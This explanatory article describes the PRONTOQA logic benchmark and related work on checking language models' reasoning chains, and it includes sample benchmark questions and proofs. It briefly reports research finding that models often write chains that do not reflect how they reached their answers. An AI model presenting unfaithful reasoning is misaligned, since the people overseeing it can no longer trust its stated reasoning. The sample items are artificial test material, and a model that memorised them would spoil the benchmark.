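# Checking the Reasoning Steps of Language Models with Synthetic Ontology Benchmarks such as PRONTOQA

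## Answers, reasoning chains and proofs

PRONTOQA is a test of logical reasoning for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Each question describes a small world in which, for example, every cat is a carnivore and every carnivore is a mammal, and then asks whether a statement about that world is true or false. Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, introduced the test to examine the reasoning a model writes before it answers. A program generates each question together with a proof of its answer, so a program can also check whether each sentence of the model's reasoning follows logically.

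The same need for a check arises in school. A pupil can reach the right answer by a wrong method, and a grader who looks only at the final answer will not notice. On a true-or-false question, even guessing gives the right answer half the time.

### Why models write out their reasoning

A reasoning chain, often called a "chain of thought" or a "trace", is the series of intermediate sentences that a model writes before its final answer. The practice has become standard since *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed how much it helps. At the time, prompts usually gave the model a few solved examples, each a question with its bare answer, followed by the new question. Wei and colleagues changed only the examples, adding the working to each. One of their test questions asks how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with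 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when given the bare examples. When given the worked examples, it subtracted 20 from 23, added 6 and answered 9. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the method raised accuracy from 16% to 47% on GSM8K, a collection of math word problems.

Wei and colleagues tested two simple explanations for why writing steps down helps. The first was that the model merely benefits from producing more text before it answers. When they had it write a row of dots as long as the equation it needed, it did about as well as with no chain at all. The second was that the worked examples just help the model recall relevant facts. When they had it write the chain after the answer, the gain again disappeared. So the steps need to have content and come before the answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) offers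 a theoretical reason, drawing on theorems by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal. A model can carry out only a limited number of computations in sequence for each piece of text it produces, while some problems need more steps as they get larger. Writing down an intermediate result lets the model read it back and continue from there.

Newer models need no worked examples, because their developers train them to write a chain. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced one of the first, o1. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the behavior that earned a reward more likely. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI hid o1's raw chain and showed users a model-generated summary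 instead, which makes the steps harder for people outside the company to check.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives a fuller account of how such training can work. The developers trained a model called R1-Zero on the sum of two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct final answer and one for putting its reasoning between designated markers. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and its chains grew longer and began to include checks and second attempts. But neither reward depended on whether the reasoning was sound, so a chain with a faulty step could earn as much as a proof if its final answer was correct.

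Leading models now normally produce chains of this kind. According to Google Cloud's documentation, users cannot turn off "thinking" for Gemini 3 Pro. Google Cloud offers four levels of thinking for the newer Gemini 4 Hydrogen, with "high" as the default.

### Fae the cat

Saparov and He illustrate PRONTOQA with a question about a cat named Fae. It has four parts: context, query, reasoning chain and label.

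The context is a short paragraph of facts. In this example, its seven sentences state that every cat is a carnivore, no carnivore is herbivorous, carnivores are mammals, mammals are warm-blooded, mammals are vertebrates, vertebrates are animals, and animals are multicellular. The query introduces an individual and asks about it: "Fae is a cat. True or false: Fae is not herbivorous." A five-sentence reasoning chain follows, and then the label, "True". In a test, the prompt gives the model a few complete examples and then a new context and query, and the model must produce the chain and the label.

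The context describes an ontology, which here means a set of concepts with "every A is a B" relations between them and properties attached to them. Fae's ontology is a single chain that runs from cat up through carnivore, mammal and vertebrate to animal. Some of these concepts have a property, such as "warm-blooded" for mammal.

To check reasoning mechanically, one needs a notation in which each sentence has exactly one meaning. PRONTOQA uses first-order logic, where "every cat is a carnivore" becomes

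∀x (cat(x) → carnivore(x))

The sign ∀ means "for every", and the letter x is a variable that can stand for any individual. The expression cat(x) means "x is a cat", and carnivore(x) means "x is a carnivore". The arrow means "if … then", and the outer brackets show which part of the formula "for every" applies to. The whole formula means that for every x, if x is a cat, then x is a carnivore. Replacing the variable with a name gives a statement about a single individual, such as cat(fae), "Fae is a cat". The only other sign used in the example is ¬, which means "not".

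The notation removes ambiguity even from sentences this simple. PRONTOQA's wording for the second fact is "Every carnivore is not herbivorous", which in everyday English might mean only that some carnivores are not herbivorous. The formula ∀x (carnivore(x) → ¬herbivorous(x)) can only mean that no carnivore is herbivorous.

A premise is a statement that one argues from, and a conclusion is the statement one arrives at. The rule that leads from one to the other in PRONTOQA is modus ponens: from "every A is a B" and "x is an A", one may conclude "x is a B". Logic textbooks often split this into two moves, first applying the general rule to the individual ("if Fae is a cat, then Fae is a carnivore") and then drawing the conclusion. Saparov and He treat the pair as one step and call it a hop. A proof is a series of steps in which every premise either comes from the question or is the conclusion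 of an earlier step, and which ends at the statement that one set out to prove. Fae's reasoning chain is such a proof, and each of its sentences has a definite place in it:

| | Sentence | Formula | Place in the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fae is a cat. | cat(fae) | premise from the query |
| 2 | Cats are carnivores. | ∀x (cat(x) → carnivore(x)) | premise from the context |
| 3 | Fae is a carnivore. | carnivore(fae) | conclusion from 1 and 2, by modus ponens |
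| 4 | Every carnivore is not herbivorous. | ∀x (carnivore(x) → ¬herbivorous(x)) | premise from the context |
| 5 | Fae is not herbivorous. | ¬herbivorous(fae) | conclusion from 3 and 4, by modus ponens |

The proof takes two hops. The other five sentences of the context hold in Fae's world but play no part in it.

### Right, valid and faithful

People discussing whether a model "really reasoned" often conflate three questions: whether its answer is right, whether its reasoning chain is a valid derivation of that answer, and whether the chain reflects the computation that produced the answer.

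A program can easily check the answer by comparing the model's "True" or "False" with the stored label. The model's label accuracy is the share of questions on which the two match.

Nwadike and colleagues call a reasoning chain valid when each step is correct under the rules of the problem's domain and the steps are consistent with one another and with the final conclusion. Validity doesn't depend on whether the statements are true in the real world. For example, one sentence in Fae's context is arguably false, because a shark is a carnivore in the everyday sense but not a mammal, yet "Fae is a mammal" still follows from the context.

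A model can reach the right answer through an invalid chain, as an invented example shows. Suppose the context is "Every lorp is a dax. Every dax is blue. Every fim is blue." The query is whether Sam, a lorp, is blue. A model writes, "Sam is a lorp. Every lorp is a fim. Sam is a fim. Every fim is blue. Sam is blue. True." The label is correct, because Sam is a dax and every dax is blue. But the chain is not a proof, because nothing in the context implies that every lorp is a fim.

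A model can give the right label after a faulty chain of reasoning. But if the premises do not contradict each other, a chain that correctly derives "Sam is blue" from them guarantees that "True" is the right label.

Wei and colleagues made an early count, by hand, of how often correct answers come from unsound reasoning. They read 50 chains that had led LaMDA, a Google model, to correct answers on GSM8K, and found 48 of them sound. The other two had reached the right number by coincidence. The sample is small and comes from one model doing arithmetic, where a lucky answer is improbable. Lucky answers are much more likely when there are only two possible answers. The researchers also read 50 chains that had ended in wrong answers, and judged 46% of them almost correct, with only a minor mistake such as a calculation error or one missing step. A score based only on answers therefore doesn't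 separate unsound chains that reach the right answer by luck from sound ones, or nearly correct chains from badly wrong ones.

Faithfulness is harder to assess because it concerns the model as well as the text. The model's answer need not depend on the reasoning steps written before it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a faithful response as one in which the question shapes the reasoning chain and the chain shapes the answer. In an unfaithful response, information passes from the question to the answer without going through the chain, which may look plausible while contributing nothing.

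In the Sam example, suppose a model answers "True" merely because the word "blue" appears in the context, then writes out the correct proof by way of dax. Its answer is right and its chain is valid, but the chain is unfaithful. Suppose another model does use the mistaken rule that lorps are fims, and writes that rule down. Its chain is invalid but faithful. A reader can't tell from the two texts alone which one describes the model's computation. To find out, researchers have to experiment on the model, for instance by changing a step and checking whether the answer changes. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews several experiments which suggest that chains often fail to reflect what produced the answer.

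The way developers train reasoning models also gives a reason to expect unfaithful chains. Pavel Izmailov, an assistant professor at New York University who also works with the reasoning-model team at the AI company Anthropic, doubts that the training gives models an incentive to write faithful chains. "I would say the chances are not very high," he told Quanta Magazine, according to NYU's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*. R1-Zero's training is consistent with his doubt, since its rewards did not depend on the chain's content.

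Researchers disagree about how useful a chain is if it may be unfaithful. Wei and colleagues called it "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model", though they added that a full account of the computation behind an answer remained an open question. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that such rationales can mislead and are neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretation of a model. Nwadike and colleagues accept that chains can be unfaithful but see no reason to stop examining them. They treat faithfulness as something to measure and improve, and validity as the property most directly relevant to claims about reasoning ability. That seems right for a claim such as "this model can produce a correct proof", which a valid chain supports regardless of the computation behind it. But validity, which is what PRONTOQA checks,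 would be a poor basis for a claim about why the model answered as it did.

### Where PRONTOQA came from

The direct inspiration was *ProofWriter*, a dataset and model from the Allen Institute for AI (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020). A ProofWriter question also consists of facts and rules in simple English, with a statement to judge. In one example, Charlie is blue and big, blue people are kind, kind people are young, and anyone both big and young is quiet. The question is whether Charlie is quiet. The data include the answer and every possible proof of it, so Tafjord and colleagues could score answers and proofs separately.

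On questions that needed proofs of depth five, both ProofWriter and an older system, PRover, gave the right answer 99.3% of the time, but ProofWriter's proof was correct in 86.4% of cases and PRover's in only 65.1%. A proof had to match one of the stored proofs exactly, so a single wrong link made it fail. But under the same rule, ProofWriter had scored 98.7% and PRover 93.1% on proofs of depth one. Proof accuracy therefore fell as the proofs got longer, while the answers stayed almost perfect.

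Both of those systems had been trained on this kind of problem. Saparov and He wanted to study general-purpose models that had seen only a few examples in the prompt, and they found the existing tests unsuitable. FOLIO, a set of human-written logic questions, had no proofs that a program could easily parse, and its users scored only the labels. GSM8K covered only mathematics. ProofWriter had parseable proofs, but its generating code was not available, and experimenters could not control whether a question's content agreed with the real world.

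A model trained on a lot of text about cats may recall that they eat meat and answer "True" to the question about Fae without using the context. PRONTOQA, short for "Proof and Ontology-Generated Question-Answering", therefore lets the experimenter choose a world that agrees with reality, as Fae's broadly does, or one that contradicts it, for example by making all mammals cats. The world can also consist of creatures such as the "wumpus", about which the model has no facts to recall. Saparov and He presented the work in 2023 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They regard the step-by-step analysis of the chains, more than the questions themselves, as its main contribution.

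## How a yes-or-no question can be answered correctly without valid reasoning

A model can get a true-or-false question right without a valid proof by guessing, picking up on a pattern in the wording, recalling a fact from its training, proving something other than what was asked, or making a mistake that happens not to change the answer. Better question design prevents some of these, but someone has to read the steps to detect the others.

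### Guessing

Suppose a model solves a share *s* of the questions on a test and tosses a coin for the rest. It gets all of the solved questions right and, on average, half of the others, so its label accuracy is

*s* + (1 − *s*)/2

A model that solves 200 out of 400 questions and guesses on the rest will get about 100 more right, for a score of about 75%. About a third of its correct answers are then guesses. If *a* is the label accuracy, the estimated fraction of questions the model solved is *s* = 2*a* − 1, but this doesn't identify which correct answers were guesses.

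The "half" in this formula depends on the labels and on the model's habits. If a model always answers "False" when it is unsure, it gets exactly those unsolved questions right whose label is False. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, noticed that models often do fall back on "False". Some of their test questions came from PRONTOQA-OOD, a later extension of PRONTOQA, and all of those had the label "True". On such a set the fallback earns nothing, while a model that always fell back on "True" would get a perfect score. For a model that solves half of the questions, the possible scores range widely:

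| Labels of the unsolved questions | Answer when unsure | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| half True, half False | coin toss, or always the same | 75% |
| 70% False | always "False" | 85% |
| all True | always "False" | 50% |
| all True | always "True" | 100% |

The original PRONTOQA balances its True and False labels. After producing a proof, the generator uses either the proof's conclusion or its negation as the query, each with probability 0.5. For example, a proof that Fae is not herbivorous can yield the query "Fae is not herbivorous" (True) or "Fae is herbivorous" (False).

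In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) gave 24 models the same 300 short formal proofs, half of them faulty, and asked whether each was correct. Some models strongly favored one answer. DeepSeek-V3 rejected 291 proofs, and Llama-3.1-405B accepted 84%. Because the set was balanced, DeepSeek-V3 scored only 46%. If nine out of ten proofs had been faulty, a model that rejected a random 97% of the proofs would have scored about 88%.

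Arkoudas and Batzoglou also scored the same task more strictly. To get credit for rejecting a proof, a model had to identify the first error, so a lucky "no" was no longer enough, although a lucky "yes" to a sound proof still earned full credit. GPT-4o's score fell from 51% to 23%, and that of o3, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, fell from 92% to 82%. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, fell only from 97% to 94%.

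Another remedy is to ask for an answer that is hard to guess. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, studied physics problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions, and kept only those that require an exact answer. A true-or-false test can't use this remedy. Balanced labels make the average effect of random guessing predictable, but telling a guess from a solution in a single case requires reading the chain of reasoning.

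### Surface cues

The wording of a question sometimes reveals its label. Saparov and He found a cue in their own questions that let InstructGPT, the OpenAI model at the center of their study, predict the labels almost perfectly until they added a sentence to block the cue.

Suppose the context includes these three sentences: "Every cat is a carnivore. Every carnivore is a mammal. Every mammal is a vertebrate." The query is "Sally is a cat. True or false: Sally is a vertebrate." A proof takes three hops, from cat to carnivore to mammal to vertebrate. A much quicker method is to find the sentence that ends in "a vertebrate" and check whether it contains "not". This works because, without a distractor, the context contains exactly one sentence that affirms or denies the queried property. The answer is "True" if that sentence is "Every mammal is a vertebrate" and "False" if it is "Every mammal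 is not a vertebrate". The first half of the sentence doesn't matter, so the model can answer correctly without working out whether Sally is a mammal.

To keep the cue from revealing the answer, the generator adds a distractor sentence that assigns the opposite property to a new concept unconnected to the rest of the ontology. In Sally's case, it might add "Every insect is not a vertebrate" at a random place in the context. The quick search now finds one sentence for each answer. To choose between them, the model has to determine whether Sally is a mammal or an insect, most directly by following the chain from cat.

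Even so, the distractor leaves a fainter cue. "Insect" appears in only one sentence, while "mammal" also appears in "Every carnivore is a mammal". A model could therefore rely on whichever sentence has a subject that appears elsewhere, without tracing the chain. This illustrates how hard it is to be sure that no cue is left, though it doesn't mean that any model uses this one.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* that some cues are inherent in logic problems. They trained BERT, an older, small language model, on puzzles made of facts and if-then rules, in which the label was "True" if the queried statement could be proved. Adding a rule can make new proofs possible but never invalidates an existing one, so puzzles with more rules tend to have more provable statements. In one of their datasets, 49.9% of the puzzles with 38 rules were labeled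 "True", compared with 92.7% of those with 80 rules. A model could therefore do well on the long puzzles by using only the number of rules to predict the label.

When Zhang and colleagues rebalanced the training data so that the number of rules (up to 80) no longer predicted the label, BERT did better on puzzles built by a different procedure, and its accuracy on the deepest of these rose from 57.3% to 68.1%. But the number of facts and the average length of the rules were also cues to the label, and cues in combination predict it better than each does alone. Balancing the labels for just one combination of the three would have required generating at least 55 times as many puzzles as they kept. They concluded that removing all such cues together is infeasible.

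PRONTOQA sets each label by a coin flip independent of the context, so a model cannot predict the label by counting rules or from any other feature of the context alone. A cue has to depend on how the context relates to the query, as the mention of "vertebrate" did. Careful question design can remove the cues that people have thought of. Reading the steps can reveal that a model used some other cue, but not if the model then writes a correct proof.

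### Recall

The distractor about insects does nothing to stop a model that simply recalls that cats have backbones.

Nwadike and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can answer correctly without valid reasoning. In memorization, the model reproduces text it has seen before, almost word for word. In what they call comprehension, it relies on learned associations. One of their examples is a multiple-choice question about where Sammy might go to find people, with options that include "the desert" and "populated areas". A model can pick the right answer from the association between "people" and "populated", without a chain of steps.

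Question design works well for preventing a model from answering from recalled facts. PRONTOQA's invented creatures force a model to rely on the context. Its worlds that contradict reality go further, because a recalled fact will often lead to the wrong label. Saparov and He compared true, false and invented worlds to measure how much real-world knowledge contributes.

A model may also answer correctly because a fixed set of test questions ended up in its training data and it memorized the answers. A generator can produce new questions for every test, and Nwadike and colleagues point to a similar remedy for GSM8K, in which researchers replaced the fixed problems with many controlled variants. Familiarity with the type of question is harder to rule out. Nwadike and colleagues argue that a model that has seen three problems of some kind may still have to reason about the fourth, but after ten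 thousand it can answer the next one by completing a familiar pattern. Saparov and He published their questions and the code that generates them, so later models may have been trained on many questions of this type. Questions with a different structure would test such models better than questions with only new names.

### Proving a different statement

In one case that Zheng and colleagues collected, GPT-3.5 was asked whether Fiona is not big. It reasoned about Anne instead, ending with the rule that if Anne is white then Anne is big, and the conclusion that Anne is big. Each step was correct, but Anne's size has no bearing on Fiona's. The model still got the right label because the statement about Fiona happened to be true.

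Each PRONTOQA question names only one individual, so a model cannot confuse two individuals, but it can still prove the wrong thing about the one named. Saparov and He give an example that asks whether Alex, a zumpus, is hot. The correct proof leads through three other concepts to "Alex is a dumpus", and then, by "Every dumpus is not hot", to the answer "False". InstructGPT reached "Alex is a dumpus" without a mistake, but then departed from the correct proof by applying a different rule, "Dumpuses are vumpuses". It later made up a rule that is not in the context and finished with "Alex is feisty. True".

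Alex is feisty, since all zumpuses are, but the question was whether Alex is hot. InstructGPT's answer was marked wrong only because the label was "False". If the generator had randomly produced the query "Alex is not hot" instead, the same chain and final answer would have been marked correct.

Yeadon and colleagues found a similar case in a physics problem about a violin with a mute on its bridge. Part of the question was whether a certain resonance frequency goes up or down. The model's answer was "down", and its stated reason was that an amplitude decreases. The answer was correct, but the frequency goes down because the mute adds mass.

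No wording of the question can keep a model from proving a statement other than the one it was asked about. With balanced labels, answers based on such proofs tend to be right about half the time, so the score doesn't distinguish them from guesses. A reader can detect them by reading the steps and comparing the last conclusion with the query. Checking only whether each sentence about Anne was correct would not have revealed the error.

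### Errors that leave the answer unchanged

When a question has only two possible answers, two mistakes can easily cancel out. In an invented example, the context is "Every lorp is a dax. Every dax is not blue", and the query is "Sam is a lorp. True or false: Sam is not blue." A model overlooks the "not" in the second rule and concludes that Sam is blue. It also overlooks the "not" in the query, so it decides that its conclusion matches and answers "True", which is correct.

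Other mistakes do not affect the conclusion. In another case from Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4o started from the premises that the tiger eats the dog and that if someone eats the dog, the dog needs the bear. It then added "The dog eats the dog", which did not follow from anything, and concluded that the dog needs the bear. The proof is valid without the added sentence.

Harmless errors of this sort seem to be common among the mistakes strong models make on the way to a right answer. Yeadon and colleagues examined 24 physics solutions by leading models that had a correct answer but an error in the reasoning. In eight, the model made the error in a line of thought it was only exploring, or corrected it before concluding. Seven errors concerned side remarks, and seven were slips in calculation or algebra that did not affect the requested result. Only two solutions lacked a valid argument for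 their answer. One was the violin problem. The other asked how many of a set of calculated values lie below 14. The model wrongly argued that two of the values, about 11.79 and 11.85, must be identical, but both lie below 14, so the count was still right. With so few cases, these numbers are only a rough guide.

Asking for an exact number makes errors less likely to cancel out, but a correct answer in any format can still come with a false side remark, which can only be found by reading the reasoning. The reader then has to decide whether the remark matters. Saparov and He count a chain as a correct proof if acceptable steps lead from the premises to the conclusion, even if the chain also includes an invalid step that the proof doesn't use. The chain about the dog and the bear passes by that standard but fails by that of Yeadon and colleagues, who marked the first false statement in each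 solution, whatever its effect.

### The case for scoring labels

Scoring only the final answer still has advantages. It takes little computation, because a program only has to compare one word. It needs no parser to turn sentences into logic, so it works however the model phrases its reasoning. It also accepts any correct reasoning, while a comparison with a stored proof can penalize a model for leaving out an obvious step or reaching the answer in an unexpected way.

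Checking the steps can also fail. Zheng and colleagues translate chains into logical formulas before checking them, and their method failed on about 32% of the cases from FOLIO, the human-written questions. Human readers have trouble too. Yeadon and colleagues had physicists and a pair of AI models review solutions independently. The two groups agreed on whether the final answer was right for 95.6% of the solutions, but on whether the reasoning contained an error for only 79.3%. When both named a first faulty step, they picked the same one about half the time.

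Label scoring gives full credit to right answers with flawed derivations, which Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) call "lucky guesses" in *PRIME*. Such answers made up about 17% of the science and engineering responses that their annotators read.

Saparov and He defend label accuracy to some extent. Across their 48 experiments, it tended to rise and fall with their most lenient measure of proof accuracy, which they took as a sign that it is a suitable measure of reasoning. This is a fair argument for using label accuracy to compare models or conditions, but a weaker one for using it to estimate how often a model can prove its answer. If a model solves a share *s* of the questions and guesses at random between true and false on the rest, its label accuracy is (1 + *s*)/2, which is perfectly correlated with *s* but higher than *s* whenever *s* is below 100%. The correlation also depends on the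 distractors. Without them, InstructGPT could get nearly every label right from the wording alone, so its label accuracy would have been almost useless for judging its proofs.

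## How the questions and their proofs are generated

PRONTOQA's generator makes each question in four steps. It builds an ontology, finds a proof in it, turns the ontology into the context, and turns the proof into the query, the reasoning chain and the label. Because the proof exists before the question, nobody has to solve the question to find the right answer.

### A three-hop question from start to finish

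Saparov and He used only linear ontologies, in which the concepts form a single line and each is a subtype of the one above it. A line has between 3 and 10 concepts, and each may also have a property. Here is a new example with five concepts, using words of the kind found in PRONTOQA:

| Concept | Next concept up | Property |
|---|---|---|
| dumpus | none | angry |
| rompus | dumpus | luminous |
| impus | rompus | none |
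| wumpus | impus | not shy |
| jompus | wumpus | large |

The generator picks a starting concept at random and names an individual that belongs to it. Suppose it picks "wumpus" and the name Max. The proof begins with the fact wumpus(max). From there the generator walks up the line, applying modus ponens once per hop, until it reaches the requested number of hops. With three hops, the walk can go like this:

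1. From wumpus(max) and ∀x (wumpus(x) → impus(x)), conclude impus(max).
2. From impus(max) and ∀x (impus(x) → rompus(x)), conclude rompus(max).
3. From rompus(max) and ∀x (rompus(x) → luminous(x)), conclude luminous(max).

The third hop could instead have gone to the next concept and ended with dumpus(max).

To write the context, the generator turns every link and every property into a sentence. It uses a small grammar, which here means a fixed set of sentence patterns, so the link from wumpus to impus may come out as "Every wumpus is an impus" or as "Wumpuses are impuses". It also inserts a distractor, in this case a sentence about yumpuses:

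> Dumpuses are angry. Every rompus is a dumpus. Each rompus is luminous. Impuses are rompuses. Every yumpus is not luminous. Every wumpus is an impus. Wumpuses are not shy. Each jompus is a wumpus. Jompuses are large.

The query opens with the starting fact. Suppose the coin flip that sets the label selects the negation of the proof's conclusion:

> Max is a wumpus. True or false: Max is not luminous.

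The reasoning chain is the proof written out in order, followed by the label:

> Max is a wumpus. Every wumpus is an impus. Max is an impus. Impuses are rompuses. Max is a rompus. Each rompus is luminous. Max is luminous. False

Four of the seven sentences in the chain repeat statements from the question, and the other three are conclusions of hops. Saparov and He's formal system has one rule for each kind of sentence. The first allows a proof to use any statement given in the question, and the second is modus ponens. A proof with *n* hops therefore has 2*n* + 1 sentences, each the conclusion of exactly one step.

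The concepts form a single line, but a solver still has to choose the useful step when more than one is valid. "Max is a wumpus" implies both that Max is an impus and that Max is not shy, but theaforementioned second fact does not help the proof. Similarly, "Max is a rompus" implies both that Max is luminous and that Max is a dumpus.

### Why a program can check the steps

A program can grade a model's chain of thought because every sentence the grammar produces has exactly one logical form and every question has exactly one proof.

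The grammar can express one formula in several ways. For example, "Each rompus is luminous" and "Rompuses are luminous" both stand for ∀x (rompus(x) → luminous(x)). But each sentence stands for only one formula, so a program can apply the grammar in reverse to recover the formula from the sentence.

Generated sentences do not always have such a clear meaning. In *Certify What You Plant*, Juran, Kachler and Sileo (2026) found that FLD×2, a large set of generated logic problems, usually words general rules with "some" or "something". One rule reads "Some man is unplanned if the one is a kind of a shadowed". Models often interpreted such sentences as being about a particular thing. Juran and colleagues changed only the quantifier word in 161 problems, for example from "something" to "everything". The accuracy of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, rose from 59% to 66%, and that of DeepSeek-V4-Flash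 rose from 58% to 63%. Both gains are borderline for a sample of this size, but they suggest that some apparent logical errors were misreadings.

Because each question has only one proof, a program can easily detect when a model departs from it. The only route from wumpus to luminous goes through impus and rompus, so if a model writes "Max is a dumpus", the program can mark the step as a detour without searching for another proof that uses it. By contrast, some of the depth-five ProofWriter questions that Tafjord and colleagues generated have more than 3,000 proofs.

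However, a PRONTOQA proof is unique only if modus ponens is the only way to combine statements. A solver that can also merge two general rules could combine "every wumpus is an impus" and "every impus is a rompus" into "every wumpus is a rompus". It could then conclude that Max is a rompus without stating that Max is an impus. With such merging, the starting fact and three rules in Max's question can be combined into five different proofs of three steps each, and no step occurs in all five. Juran and colleagues describe the same effect for a chain of five hops, which has 42 such proofs.

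The proof that a generator builds into a problem may include steps that other proofs of the same problem avoid. ProofWriter questions of depth five have an average of 4.7 unavoidable steps, but FLD×2 problems of the same stated depth have only about two. So the number of hops in a PRONTOQA question exactly measures the work required under PRONTOQA's own rules, but a solver with a richer set of rules can avoid any particular intermediate conclusion.

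### The three controls

Saparov and He varied the number of hops, the order of the sentences in the context, and the relation between the invented world and the real one. They generated 400 questions for each combination and put eight solved examples, generated with the same settings, before each question.

The PRONTOQA experiments used proofs of one, three and five hops. Every hop applies the same rule, so a harder rule cannot explain why a model does worse on longer proofs. Longer text could be part of the cause. A five-hop proof needs a line of at least five concepts, while a one-hop proof fits into any world, so questions with long proofs tend to have longer contexts.

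The sentences can follow the order of the proof or reverse it. Max's context is in top-down order, starting from the most general concept, so the first rule used in the proof appears after the last one. In bottom-up order, the context would begin with jompuses and end with dumpuses, and a solver could find the three rules in order in a single pass through the text. The two versions contain the same statements and have the same proof, so any difference in accuracy between them must come from finding the rules in the text. The released code can also shuffle the sentences.

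Premise order also affects accuracy on other datasets. *Large Language Models Meet Symbolic Provers for Logical Reasoning Evaluation* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on generated problems of six to nine steps, with all distracting statements removed. The model solved 62% of them when the premises followed the order of the proof and 57% when they were shuffled.

The third control is whether the world is fictional, true or false. A false world is a randomly generated hierarchy of real words. Comparing true and false worlds with fictional ones shows how much real-world knowledge helps when it matches the hierarchy and hinders when it conflicts.

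The generator picks the hierarchy for each true world from three that Saparov and He wrote by hand, because a random process would hardly ever produce a true one. If it picks each equally often, about 96% of prompts contain at least one solved example from the same hierarchy as the test question. A model's advantage in true worlds could therefore come partly from copying the examples rather than from its knowledge of animals.

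### Comparison with ProofWriter, FOLIO and SimpleLogic

Saparov and He compared PRONTOQA with earlier datasets on the features they needed for their analysis. One of those datasets was SimpleLogic, a set of puzzles about facts and if-then rules that Zhang, Li and colleagues used to train BERT.

| | ProofWriter | FOLIO | SimpleLogic | PRONTOQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs that a program can easily parse | yes | no | no | yes |
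| Control over true, false and fictional worlds | no | no | no | yes |
| Control over one-place and two-place statements | no | no | yes | yes |
| Control over the deduction rules | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Generating code available | no | written by people | yes | yes |

A one-place statement is about a single thing ("Max is a wumpus"), while a two-place statement relates two things ("the tiger eats the dog"). In the last column, PRONTOQA's control over rules and kinds of statement means that the published experiments hold both fixed, using only one-place statements and one rule of inference, modus ponens.

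The older datasets cover kinds of reasoning that PRONTOQA leaves out. A ProofWriter rule, for example, can have several conditions, so a proof can have branches that meet. One version of ProofWriter counts a statement that cannot be proved as false, while another counts it as unknown, which gives a third possible answer. The first version makes reasoning harder to check, because the correct answer may be "False" only because no proof exists, and then the model has no proof to write down. In PRONTOQA, every label is based on a proof of the statement or of its negation.

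FOLIO's problems cover much more of first-order logic, including "either … or" and "if and only if". People wrote them, starting from Wikipedia pages. Arkoudas and Batzoglou find the style "conspicuously stilted", because the writers needed sentences that translate easily into formulas. For example, one problem about sea eels includes the premise "Nothing that breathes is paper".

### The limits of the original design

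PRONTOQA's questions are narrower still. Saparov and He acknowledge that their analysis covers only modus ponens, proofs of at most five hops, and sentences with simple meanings. A model never has to argue by cases, derive a contradiction, combine two separately proved facts to reach a third, or recognize that a question has no answer.

Saparov and He kept the ontologies linear so that the questions would not become too complex. A branching hierarchy, with both cats and dogs under carnivores, would add irrelevant sentences to the context but not many choices to the proof, because the proof moves up the hierarchy and each concept in a tree has only one concept directly above it. The number of choices matters more than the extra sentences for judging what PRONTOQA results show about reasoning in general. A solver has at most two options at each concept in the Max example, whereas Saparov and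 He note that a step in a mathematical proof usually has far more possible continuations.

The sentences are also stilted, because the grammar that generates them has to be simple enough for a program to parse them back into logical form. Designers of later benchmarks have differed on whether to accept this tradeoff.

### Generators of 2025 and 2026

The most direct extension of PRONTOQA is PRONTOQA-OOD (Saparov et al., 2023), which has six types of deduction rule and varies the width of proofs as well as their depth. Newer generators differ in how large their problems get and in what they supply for checking an answer. Their step counts are only roughly comparable because each generator defines depth differently.

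| Generator | Depth of problems | Answer required | Supplied for checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRONTOQA | 1 to 5 hops | True or False | label and one parseable proof |
| ProverQA | 1 to 9 steps | True, False or Uncertain | label and a reasoning chain in formulas and English |
| LogiNumSynth | adjustable | a number | number and the reasoning steps |
| ScaleLogic | adjustable | one of several statements | the correct choice |
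| QMFOL | 5 to 20 | True, False or Unknown | label |
| PROLONG | 0 to 22 | provable or not | label |
| PROOFPLANT | up to 60 rule applications | entailed, contradicted or neither | label, proof and list of unavoidable steps |

Several of these projects separate kinds of difficulty that PRONTOQA combines or omits. *QMFOL* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts with a chain of simple rules and defines depth as the chain's length. It then widens the chain by adding conditions joined with "and" or alternative conclusions joined with "or". Experimenters can set the depth, width, number of distracting rules, label and topic independently.

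Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, solved 77% of the problems without distracting rules and 50% of those with twenty. To test whether text length alone caused the drop, the researchers padded the original problems with a similar amount of meaningless text, and the model still solved 76%. The extra rules therefore caused the drop, at least for this model. The choice of topic also had a large effect on some models. DeepSeek-V3.2 in its reasoning mode solved 97% of the problems worded as statements about universities, but only 78% when the same structures were about mathematics. On the mathematics problems, it tended to bring in facts that the premises did not contain, a weakness that PRONTOQA's false worlds also test.

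*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, including Saparov, 2026) introduces ScaleLogic, which generates proofs backwards from their conclusions. The generator creates premises from which a conclusion follows, then premises from which those follow, until the proof reaches the required depth. Each new premise uses a word that appears nowhere else, which prevents accidental alternative routes to the conclusion. The generator builds one such proof for each of several candidate conclusions, then breaks all but one by deleting a premise or by inserting or removing a "not". The model has to find the conclusion that still follows.

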